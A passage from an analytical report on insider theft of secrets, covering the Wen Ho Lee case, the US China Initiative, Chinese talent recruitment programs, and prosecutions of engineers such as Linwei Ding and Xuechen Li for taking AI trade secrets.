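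The judge also pointed out to Lee that everyone agreed he had copied the files and disagreed "only about why you did it". Lee said he had wanted backups. In July 2000 prosecutors had named eight places he might have meant to help, including Australia, France and Switzerland as well as China and Taiwan, because he had looked for jobs abroad. If they were right about the jobs, his motive was his career rather than divided loyalties. In a statement in the Congressional Record (2001), a senator said that because of the FBI's poor work, nobody would ever know beyond a reasonable doubt whether Lee was a spy. But the same could be said of anyone after a bad enough investigation, and no court found that Lee was a spy.

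In 2006 Lee won $1.65 million in a settlement over government leaks about him to the press. Five news organisations paid $750,000 of it, according to Physics Today's *Ex-LANL scientist settles case* (2006). The narrow focus also harmed security. The FBI widened its inquiry beyond Los Alamos only in 1999, and the following year it shifted its attention largely to missile secrets, the Pentagon and defence contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). The Justice Department's reviewers thought the FBI could have been following those leads four years earlier.

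### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute spying and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. It soon extended to academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts. The department published no full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled one. By December 2021 it had found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted.

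That conviction rate makes the record look worse than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach. The cases against academics are stronger grounds for criticism. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was acquitted in 2021 after a first jury could not agree. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest. Federal agents arrested Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2019. A jury convicted him on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. The charges against all three men concerned forms and funding, not stealing secrets.

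Defenders of the initiative can point to real cases of theft and attempted theft. In 2021 juries convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation, and You Xiaorong, a chemist who stole formulas for the coatings inside drink cans. The department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to China. Defenders argue that the programme targets a government, not an ethnic group, and that if that government prefers to recruit people of Chinese descent, most defendants will be of Chinese descent even if prosecutors are entirely fair. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the 90% figure as proof of bias, but it does not justify arresting professors on weak charges.

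Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted from prejudice. But he said that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. Prosecutions over Chinese espionage continued under a broader strategy. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to revive the programme, but the bill did not become law.

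Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) they reported that 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to respond. A 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, is more useful here because it also included scientists who were not of Chinese descent. About 51% of scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists.

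### What a laboratory gains by suspecting a whole group

Suppose people from one country really are more likely to steal secrets. In an invented example, a laboratory employs 2,000 people from that country, of whom 3 in 10,000 would steal, and 3,000 others, of whom 1 in 10,000 would. The expected number of thieves is 0.6 in the suspected group and 0.3 outside it.

Ten such laboratories would have nine thieves between them, six from the suspected group and three from elsewhere. If security staff watched only the suspected group, they would burden 19,994 innocent people, or about 2,000 at each laboratory, and still miss a third of the thieves. Even with the risk tripled, 9,997 out of every 10,000 people in the group would never steal anything.

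Suppose the laboratories instead check for unusual file copying by anyone, and the check flags 80% of thieves and 0.5% of honest staff. Across all ten, it would flag about seven thieves and 250 innocent people. It would catch more thieves than watching the group could, and bother about one-eightieth as many innocent people.

Origin would still carry some information. Among the people flagged, about 1 in 22 from the suspected group would be guilty, compared with 1 in 64 of the others. But with only about 257 people flagged, investigators can check what each person copied and where it went, which is much better evidence than a birthplace.

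In practice nobody knows the two rates, and watching one group more closely distorts any estimate of them. Investigators who search mainly among Chinese-born engineers will find mainly Chinese-born thieves, and may then take the result as proof that they searched in the right place.

### Where AI researchers come from

The suspected group would be very large at an American AI developer. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. It classified roughly the top fifth of researchers by the country of their first degree. China accounted for 47% and the United States for 18%. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had earned that degree in China and 37% in the United States.

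Most of these researchers seem to stay in America. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and reported in 2025 that 87 still were. Both counts have limits. A first degree doesn't establish a researcher's citizenship, let alone their loyalty, and conference papers provide little information about companies that have stopped publishing. The 87 had also settled in America before relations with China worsened, so younger researchers may choose differently.

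Several proposals from 2025 would restrict access by nationality. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to bar citizens of China, Russia and three other countries from the national laboratories unless they got a waiver. Another bill would have stopped Chinese citizens from getting student visas. Neither bill dealt with employees of private AI companies, but the visa bill would have cut off a main source of those employees. Export rules already treat showing certain controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to the employee's country, unless the employee has permanent residence. The government could therefore restrict access to AI secrets without a new kind of law.

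Supporters of restrictions have two serious arguments. The first is that Beijing can put pressure on employees' relatives, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist intelligence work. The second is that a company cannot take back stolen model weights, so even a small difference in risk might matter. But an American thief would do the same damage, so the second argument supports tighter control of the weights for everyone at least as strongly as it supports excluding some staff.

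The strongest objection to exclusion is that it can send the expertise it was meant to protect to a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government took away his security clearance over alleged communist ties. After five years of restrictions, it let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

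Milder signals can also drive people away. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote that Anthropic's statements about China were about 40% of his reason for leaving. This was a lawful move between two Western developers, and a single case doesn't establish a trend. But an employer with hundreds of Chinese-born employees has to consider how many would leave for similar reasons and go to Beijing or Shenzhen instead.

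### Loyalty to one's own government

Chung and Pollard helped a foreign state against their own. An insider at a private company may instead pass secrets to a government he has ordinary reasons to serve, because he is its citizen. A Chinese national who gives an American developer's files to Beijing betrays his employer, but he may not feel divided. In a similar case, American prosecutors in 2019 accused Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, of looking up users' private data for Saudi officials. He had left for Saudi Arabia in 2015 and has not stood trial, so the charge remains unproven.

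The same thing could happen with an American engineer at an American AI company. He might think his managers are keeping a dangerous capability from Washington, or that the armed forces need a model the company will not sell them, and so copy the training methods and give them to a U.S. intelligence agency. The economic espionage law would not apply because he helped his own government, and the ordinary trade-secret law might not apply either if he did not intend anyone to profit. He could still lose his job and be sued.

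His inhibitions would be much weaker than Chung's. He would have no foreign handler to meet, he could tell himself he was doing his duty, and the government would be reluctant to prosecute its own source. British or French researchers at American companies could reason the same way about helping their own governments, and Pollard's case shows that friendly governments accept such offers.

Herbig's counts leave out Americans who secretly helped their own government, so it is hard to say how common such cases are. A company that screened its staff only for foreign ties would also miss these people.

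## How state talent programs recruit scientists

A government that wants a foreign laboratory's knowledge can hire its scientists instead of paying them to spy. State talent programs offer scientists abroad salaries, research money or posts to bring their expertise to the sponsoring country. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008. In the last stage of the usual account, states recruit experts with jobs and grants, and this program is the main example.

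### From the first approach to the contract

China began sending large numbers of students abroad after 1978, and in the 1990s it began to reward scientists for coming back. In 2001 five government bodies extended the rewards to people who stayed abroad. Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) lists seven services the 2001 policy covered, including taking a part-time post in China and using a foreign institute to train staff for Chinese employers. Strider counted more than 470 talent programs, some belonging to a single city or university.

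The first contact may come from someone the scientist already knows. Chen Shiyi, an expert on turbulence, worked at Los Alamos in the 1990s. In 2015 he became president of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he hired several former colleagues from the laboratory. Recruitment agencies also write to strangers, and some scientists apply without being approached.

The applicant typically has a Chinese host, such as a university or a company, and explains in the application what she would bring to China. A successful applicant signs a contract. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a three-year contract with the Wuhan University of Technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses* gives the terms as a salary of up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 for living expenses and more than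 $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan.

In return, the recruit works for the host and may have to recruit others. Strider reports that contracts typically require recruits who are still abroad to train visiting researchers from China, often without their employer's knowledge. Some of those visitors may later receive offers too.

The program's senior and youth branches offered different terms:

| | Thousand Talents | Young Thousand Talents |
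|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Leading scientists and entrepreneurs | Researchers under 40 |
| One-off payment | 1 million yuan (about $155,000) | 500,000 yuan (about $77,500) |
| Research money | 3–5 million yuan | 1–3 million yuan |
| Job abroad | Recruits could often keep it | Recruits had to move to China full-time |

The rule on whether recruits can keep their jobs abroad probably matters most for protecting secrets, because a recruit who keeps her old job also keeps her access. According to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), the senior branch of China's talent program often allowed or even encouraged recruits to stay at their American institutions.

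In October 2018, as American scrutiny grew, details of the Thousand Talents Program began to disappear from public Chinese sources. The next year, the Chinese government merged the program into a plan for recruiting foreign experts under the science ministry. The Japan Science and Technology Agency also lists an "Enlightenment Plan" among China's programs for attracting overseas talent. This is apparently the agency's translation of Qiming, a newer program.

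### Four things a scientist can do with an offer

A scientist who accepts can resign and move to China openly, or keep her job and take a second post in China, which she can disclose to her employer or hide. She can also steal her employer's secrets so that she has something to offer.

Only the theft is a betrayal of secrets. A laboratory may lose its best physicist to an open move, but she is entitled to leave and use her general skills elsewhere. If she discloses a second post, her employer can refuse permission or keep her away from sensitive work. If she hides the post, her employer loses that choice, and she may commit a crime such as lying to a government agency. The concealment is also a reason to check whether she has copied anything, but it doesn't prove that she has, because she may be hiding only the salary or the time she spends away.

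### Several motives in one offer

An offer can appeal to several motives at once. According to an American counterintelligence report described in The Washington Times (2025), a Chinese recruitment centre offered a materials expert at a U.S. government laboratory subsidised housing, free education for family members and $550,000 a year for research.

The research money, unlike the salary, would pay for equipment and assistants rather than personal expenses, so it would appeal most to someone who wanted to run a laboratory. Free schooling matters to a parent. A title can confer status, and a scientist born in China may want to help the country or live near ageing parents. Salary and research money both fall under "money" in MICE, although they may attract very different people.

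The best evidence on which of these matters comes from the youth branch. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, compared 339 scientists who accepted its offers with 73 who declined. Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* summarises the differences before anyone moved:

| | Accepted | Declined |
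|---|---|---|
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Average research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |

These percentages imply that about 47 of the 112 people with faculty posts accepted (42%), compared with about 292 of the 300 without such posts (97%). People with faculty posts tended to have better publication records, and some were presumably older and more settled, so the post itself may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect a smaller gap if patriotism or family had been the main motive, since professors can be as attached to their country and parents as junior researchers are.

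The recruits' later careers fit this explanation. After returning, they published 27% more papers than similar scientists who stayed abroad. They were last author, the position that usually marks the head of a laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers. When Shi and colleagues adjusted for funding and team size, the ratio for last-author papers fell to 1.4. The gain in output did not appear in mathematics or theoretical physics, where researchers need less equipment.

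Many recruits therefore seem to have wanted their own laboratory and been unable to get one in the West. HKU (2023), the university where Wang works, concludes that America and the European Union should reform how they fund young scientists. Such reform might keep more of them than treating them with suspicion would. The study covers academics, though, and an engineer at a rich AI developer may already have all the equipment she wants.

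### The scientists who left Los Alamos

The company Strider reported that at least 162 scientists returned to China between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos, which still designs American nuclear weapons. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. Thirteen of the permanent staff joined Chinese talent programs.

That is about five people a year. Many of the postdoctoral researchers and visitors probably planned from the start to return to China, and at least ten had Chinese state funding that required them to. Strider does not report how many Chinese scientists left Los Alamos and stayed in the United States, so its count can't show how strongly the offers attracted people.

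The report is more convincing about military research. At least 13 of the returnees worked for Chinese defence organisations or on research those organisations sponsored. At least seven had ties to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. A Peking University laboratory that Chen directed for about a decade had a key role in developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle, a missile that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound.

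Strider's account of Zhao Yusheng, a permanent staff member with a clearance for top secret nuclear data, comes closest to describing a theft. In 2004 and 2005 Zhao led a project on very hard materials for warheads that penetrate deep into the ground. A postdoctoral researcher he had sponsored returned to China and filed a defence patent on a similar technology in 2007. Strider thinks the researcher probably used or replicated work from Los Alamos. But Zhao had written about the research in a laboratory journal in 2004, so at least the general idea may not have been secret.

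Strider says in the foreword to its report that it does not suggest anyone named there did anything illegal. Eleven members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) nevertheless wrote to the White House and the Energy Department that the report showed China had succeeded in "stealing and capitalizing on" American research. The report shows that people who had worked at Los Alamos later helped the Chinese armed forces, but it does not support the claim of stealing. Their help to China is a serious loss for the United States even if they all took only their skills.

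The company also has a commercial interest in how readers respond, because it sells security services and urges laboratories and private companies to do more to identify people whom China might recruit. This interest is more reason to be cautious about its warnings than about its count, since readers can check many of the returnees' jobs in public sources.

### Turab Lookman and Charles Lieber

On 6 June 2018, a counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked Turab Lookman, a physicist there, whether anyone had recruited him for the Thousand Talents Program or he had applied to it. He said no. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former scientist from Los Alamos National Laboratory pleads guilty in federal court* (2020), he had been recruited, had applied and had won a paid place. A judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine for the false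 denial.

Prosecutors accused Lookman of making false statements, not of passing secrets. Money may have been why he applied, but it does not fully explain why he lied, since he could have admitted the application and perhaps still taken the place. He may have feared for his job. The Energy Department began blocking its scientists from joining such programs only in 2019, but someone with access to a nuclear weapons laboratory could reasonably expect that admitting he had applied would cause trouble.

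Lieber's contract ran from at least 2012 to 2015 without Harvard's knowledge. His research group received more than $15 million in American federal grants between 2008 and 2019. In 2018 and 2019 he lied to federal authorities about his ties to Wuhan. A jury convicted him in December 2021 on two counts of false statements and four related to taxes and a Chinese bank account.

Prosecutors said Lieber had agreed to work with Wuhan in his "quest for a Nobel Prize", according to The Business Standard's *Harvard professor convicted by US jury of lying about China ties*. That would make status his motive for taking the post, though the pay of $50,000 a month may also have attracted him. Prosecutors said he hid the post to protect his career and reputation. His lawyer pointed out that nobody had charged him with illegally transferring technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Harvard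 nanoscientist found guilty of hiding money from China*.

Lieber served two days in prison and six months of house arrest. In April 2025 he moved to China, where he now runs a laboratory in Shenzhen that develops electronics to connect brains to computers. Kirton, a Reuters reporter, notes that the technology could help paralysed patients but also has potential military uses. Lieber's open move probably gave China much more of his time than the second post he had concealed. His conviction had damaged his prospects in America, so the prosecution may have helped send his expertise to China, as the treatment of Qian Xuesen did in the 1950s.

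### Xiaorong You and Chenguang Gong

Xiaorong You, a Chinese-born American chemist, stole secrets. At Coca-Cola, she tested the coatings inside drink cans. The company wanted to replace those containing the chemical BPA, and six suppliers had shared their confidential formulas with it. She was one of the few employees with access to them.

While still at Coca-Cola, she planned a company in China to make BPA-free coatings. She and a Chinese partner, the Weihai Jinhong Group, applied to the Thousand Talents Program and a provincial scheme. According to *United States v. You* (Boggs, 2023), she claimed to have developed the world's "most advanced" BPA-free technology. The grants were to subsidise her salary for four years and provide a laboratory, research funds, housing and a car.

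On 30 June 2017 Coca-Cola told her that it would lay her off in 60 days. Its security system blocked her first attempt to copy the formulas to a personal drive. On her last night as an employee she uploaded them to her Google account, then signed a statement that she had kept no confidential information. She took files from her next employer, Eastman Chemical, the day before it fired her in June 2018. A jury convicted her of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, and she received 14 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had miscalculated the loss, and he imposed 14 years again.

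Her application is good evidence of her plan but weaker evidence of patriotism. She wrote that her company would serve China's five-year plan and help to "break the international monopoly" on the coatings. Anyone applying for state money has a reason to write that way, just as an American scientist seeking Pentagon funding might say that his research will help soldiers. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, also drafted an application to a Shanghai talent program, which should be read with the same caution.

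Chenguang Gong, an engineer and dual citizen of the United States and China, applied to talent programs repeatedly between about 2014 and 2022 while working for several American companies. In 2014 he proposed making chips that convert analogue signals into digital ones, like those his employer produced. In 2020 he proposed night-vision sensors and included a video showing the model number of a sensor from a defence company where he had worked. He also travelled to China several times to seek funding, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Engineer Arrested for Allegedly Stealing Trade Secret Technology*.

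In January 2023 another company hired Gong to design infrared sensors. Around 30 March he began copying files, eventually more than 3,600, including blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space. He copied more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a competitor on 5 April. His employer dismissed him on 26 April. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in July 2025 and was sentenced to 46 months in prison that November.

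Prosecutors presented the copying as the end of a long effort to help the Chinese military. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* quotes a 2019 email in which Gong wrote that he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programs and thought he could "do something" for the country's "high-end military integrated circuits". The email may be better evidence of national loyalty than the sales language in an application, depending on whom he was trying to impress.

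But the last application prosecutors have described dates from March 2022, a year before he began copying the missile-sensor files. He may have wanted the files for another application, for his new American employer, or both. The FBI also found hundreds of confidential documents from his 2014 employer, and these tie his early proposals more closely to stolen material. Prosecutors did not charge him with economic espionage and have not publicly described any transfer of the 2023 files to China.

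### Does an offer create a motive to steal?

If the talent programs had never existed, most of the young scientists would still have wanted laboratories of their own, and many would have gone on working in someone else's. The programs gave them a way to act on an ambition they already had. Gong's eight years of applications suggest that he, too, already wanted to work on such projects in China, though the continuing prospect of funding may have kept him hoping.

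Xiaorong You's case is harder to judge. She might have started the company with her partner's money alone, but the trial judge noted evidence that the two were relying on the Chinese government to get the company running. Without the grants, the plan might have collapsed, and the formulas would have been far less useful to her. If so, the offer was part of her motive to steal, along with the profits she expected. The layoff was probably a trigger, since it gave her a deadline for copying the formulas.

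Her case also suggests how an ordinary job offer can give someone a reason to steal. Applicants compete by promising technology, and an applicant who has spent her career inside a company may own none. If she promises her employer's technology, she then has to deliver it. Barry Naughton, an economist, testified for the prosecution that applicants could still receive a grant if they brought technology they did not own. If he is right, officials are rewarding promises that some applicants can keep only by stealing.

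Her lawyers objected to Naughton's testimony that "every educated Chinese person" knows about China's strategy for acquiring technology, but the appeals court allowed it. The testimony was far weaker evidence of one chemist's intent than her own application, and prosecutors could have made most of their case without his claim.

Open offers may also prevent some thefts. A scientist who can get a good laboratory in Shenzhen through her published work has less reason to steal files, and she could lose the post if charged with a crime. Nobody has measured whether this effect outweighs the temptation to promise too much.

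### The American definition of a malign program

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress defined a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" as one that meets two conditions.

The first part of the definition concerns what the scientist gives in return for pay, research funding, travel, a title or any other benefit. *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program*, a plain-language guide from the University of Tennessee, lists several conditions, any one of which is enough. They include the unauthorised transfer of intellectual property or other non-public information, a duty to recruit other researchers, a duty to hide the arrangement from the employer, and a contract that the scientist can end only in extraordinary circumstances.

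The second part concerns the sponsor, which under FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 19237* can be a "foreign country of concern" or an entity based in one, a university on a Defense Department list, or a talent program on a similar list. The statute names China, North Korea, Russia and Iran as countries of concern.

A program can therefore be malign even if nobody steals anything. A contract with a Chinese university that pays a professor and requires her to recruit students into the same program would meet both parts of the definition. The definition makes sense as a rule for deciding who receives public money, because an agency cannot wait until a secret has been stolen. But it would be a mistake to treat everyone in a malign program as a thief.

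U.S. law requires key researchers on federally funded projects to disclose any contract with a foreign talent program, and it bars awards to projects that include anyone in a malign program. These rules don't cover an engineer at a private AI company who does no federally funded work. Her employer can require similar disclosure in her contract, but lying to a private manager is not the federal crime to which Lookman pleaded guilty.

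The House Select Committee on the CCP complained in its 2025 report *Fox in the Henhouse* that the Pentagon has listed only a small fraction of China's known talent programs. Universities have a harder time recognising the unlisted programs, but these can still meet the definition, because sponsorship by any entity based in China satisfies its second part.

### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

China is still recruiting. In June 2026 it promised more help for scientists and returnees who start companies, which China Daily's *Scientists will get govt help to start business* (2026) presented as part of a push for jobs and innovation. The next month, South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) named people who had moved openly that year, including a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. A list of ten well-known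 people gives little indication of how many moved in total, and some of the ten may have gone without help from a talent program.

Some recruiters hide who they are. The counterintelligence report that described the offer to the materials expert also described a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts at more than $300 an hour. American officials said the firm was a front for the Chinese military. An engineer who answered the ad might think the work was ordinary consulting and do it for the money, with no wish to help China.

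Chinese officials describe their programs as ordinary competition and cooperation. *Talented Young Scientist Program Celebrates 10th Anniversary* (Zhong, 2023), published in the science ministry's newspaper, presents a scheme for young foreign researchers as a way to build trust between scientists. The University of Hong Kong's account also places the youth branch among many countries' efforts to attract talent, and says India and Singapore could benefit from the West's neglect of young researchers.

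That defence is strong when scientists move openly. American universities and companies have recruited Chinese graduates for decades and gained a great deal from them, so they can hardly object when some accept a better offer at home. Even Naughton testified that the Chinese government would "rather have legally acquired technology".

Recruitment through a talent program is less like ordinary hiring when the scientist's employer doesn't know about the contract, or when the grant is for technology that belongs to someone else. Chinese agencies could answer much of the criticism by telling foreign employers about scientists' second posts and requiring applicants to prove that they own the technology they promise.

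## Money, careers and start-ups in the AI theft cases

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, applied to a Shanghai talent program in about December 2023. He had already copied nearly all the files he took from Google by May 2023, so the program is an unlikely explanation for the theft.

### Linwei Ding's second career

Ding moved from China to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, reports that he dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. At Google he took notes constantly, pasting text and screenshots from confidential documents into an app on his work laptop.

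In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China, who later introduced him to six companies there, with little success. One turned him down because he lacked experience developing graphics chips. Another worried that people used to Google's own systems might not adapt elsewhere.

The recruiter then introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up working on data security. They spoke in May 2022. On 21 May Ding turned 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The Wire China reports that he had uploaded nearly 600 documents by the end of July. Pasting the text into notes had removed the labels that Google's security software looked for.

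In June Yuan offered to make Ding chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time) plus a bonus and stock, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal document library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents, "but knowledge is not" covered once someone has left the job. So he understood the difference between stealing files and changing jobs, and by then he had been uploading files for three months.

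Ding spent the winter in China. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 he and Yuan planned to buy a large number of AI chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They pitched the plan to private investment firms in April. None invested, and one wanted more technical detail. Ding left Rongshu that month. His regular uploads, which came to more than 1,000 files, ended by 2 May.

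On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing program that funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he passed off Google's technology as his own in a demonstration video. They also said he listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, and gave an email address he had set up himself. MiraclePlus accepted him and in November took a 7% stake in his company, Zhisuan. A few days later he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms as large as the one he was offering.

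Ding was still a Google employee, and an intern was swiping Ding's badge in California to make it look as if he was in the office. On 8 December a Google investigator asked him about a smaller, more recent upload. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. That month he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. He resigned on 26 December. Then somebody told Google about his presentation in Beijing, and the FBI searched his house the day before his flight.

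On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for less than three hours, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage on 20 August. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison for the thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the restitution as nearly $190,000 and the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000.

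### What the court found about his motive

In June 2026, the judge upheld Ding's theft convictions, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which Ding had developed between September and December 2023. The judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets.

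On this reading, Ding thought of the Chinese state as a possible customer after he had taken the files. That order of events was a large part of the prosecution's problem. But wanting to make money was not itself a defence, since economic espionage requires no particular motive. The same judge had also ruled in 2025 that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported.

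According to PYMNTS, the judge had let the espionage charges go to trial partly because of a company memo about working with public universities and local governments. The indictment dates a similar memo, probably the same one, to 14 December 2023, more than seven months after the regular uploads ended.

Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, in May 2022. Their best evidence came from late 2023, when he discussed an investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, met officials of a development zone in Chongqing and listed state-owned firms as prospective customers. His talent-program application promised to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer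 and custom chips.

This reading is weak for the first uploads, because in May 2022 Ding was talking to a private company about a job and the supercomputer plan was still nine months away. It is stronger for the last uploads, because anyone planning an AI supercomputer in China in early 2023 might well have expected the state to be a customer or backer. But the investors he approached that April were private firms, and a guess about what he expected does not prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

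Prosecutors might have had a stronger case based on the downloads of December 2023, when Ding was already seeking state customers. The judge doubted that they had told the jury those downloads were a separate theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences", according to Courthouse News. The acquittal was partly due to how prosecutors argued the case, so it is poor evidence of what Ding wanted by December.

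After the verdict, an FBI assistant director said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", a claim that went further than the trial evidence. The prosecutors had been more careful in their opening statement, saying that he wanted to make himself rich, make his company succeed and help government-controlled organisations meet their goals.

The judge's findings concern whom Ding meant to benefit, but he could have wanted to build a company for money, for status or to serve his country. The most useful evidence of his motive is that, after three years of taking notes, he began to export them in May 2022, the month he first spoke to Yuan. If no Chinese company had wanted him, he would probably have kept taking notes and left them on his laptop.

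The title, the stock and later the chance to be a founder seem to have mattered more to Ding than the salary. The salary, about $178,000 a year, is unlikely to have attracted him because it was probably no more than Google was paying him, and he gave up the post in less than a year to start his own company. When an employee posted a photograph of the team on a train, Ding replied that such pictures would become historic, like those of Google or Apple.

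There is less evidence of national loyalty. Attachment to China may explain Ding's choice of destination better than his decision to take the files. He looked for work in China for years and meant to move back, but a Google engineer could also expect a grander title there than in California. He used patriotic language in an application for state money, so it proves little. When a colleague compared their situation to the hardships of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left America for China, Ding asked him to drop the subject.

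Ding told the FBI on the day of the search that he took confidential notes "only for my career". The jury never heard this, because the agents had not read him his rights. He had a reason to give the most innocent motive he could, since he was trying to persuade the agents that he had not planned to sell anything. But his explanation still fits the evidence better than spying or simple greed.

The Google engineer's lawyers said the files were personal notes that he never used, transferred or tried to sell. Prosecutors had no evidence that he sent the secrets to anyone or opened the copies after uploading them. But he still had the originals on his work laptop, so he had little need to open the copies until he left Google. He downloaded the copies just before he resigned. Prosecutors told the jury that he had uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg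 Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". To raise money, Ding had to advertise the access that a spy would try to keep secret, and the advertising got him caught. Start-ups may therefore be over-represented among the known AI thefts, because founders who pitch in public are easier to find than insiders who quietly pass files to an intelligence service.

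On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a law covering significant thefts of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), so the sanctions do not contradict Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges. China objected strongly. Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that, at the time of the August ruling, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal against the acquittal.

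### Xuechen Li and xAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets to an American rival, OpenAI. Li had joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on its Grok models. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) sets out the company's allegations.

According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of its stock in July 2025 and copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July, the day he received the last of the cash. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on 19 August. xAI found the copying during a routine check of its security logs. It says he then admitted the theft in a handwritten note, at meetings he attended with a criminal lawyer, but had also changed the password of an account containing the files.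 The complaint did not allege that he ever started work at OpenAI.

If this account is true, Li did not need money. He may have hoped the files would help him do well in his new job, wanted a record of work he regarded as partly his own, or wanted something to sell later. The alleged confession, as reported, describes what he did but does not explain why.

xAI says it let Li sell stock because it valued him and wanted to keep him. But unsold stock gives an employee a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and selling it weakens that reason. Li may have planned to leave all along and waited for the cash. In that case, the money would have affected when he left but would explain little about why he took the files.

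In September 2025 xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and an amended version on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it again. She held that asking a new recruit about past work is a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She did not rule on whether Li had copied anything.

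### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

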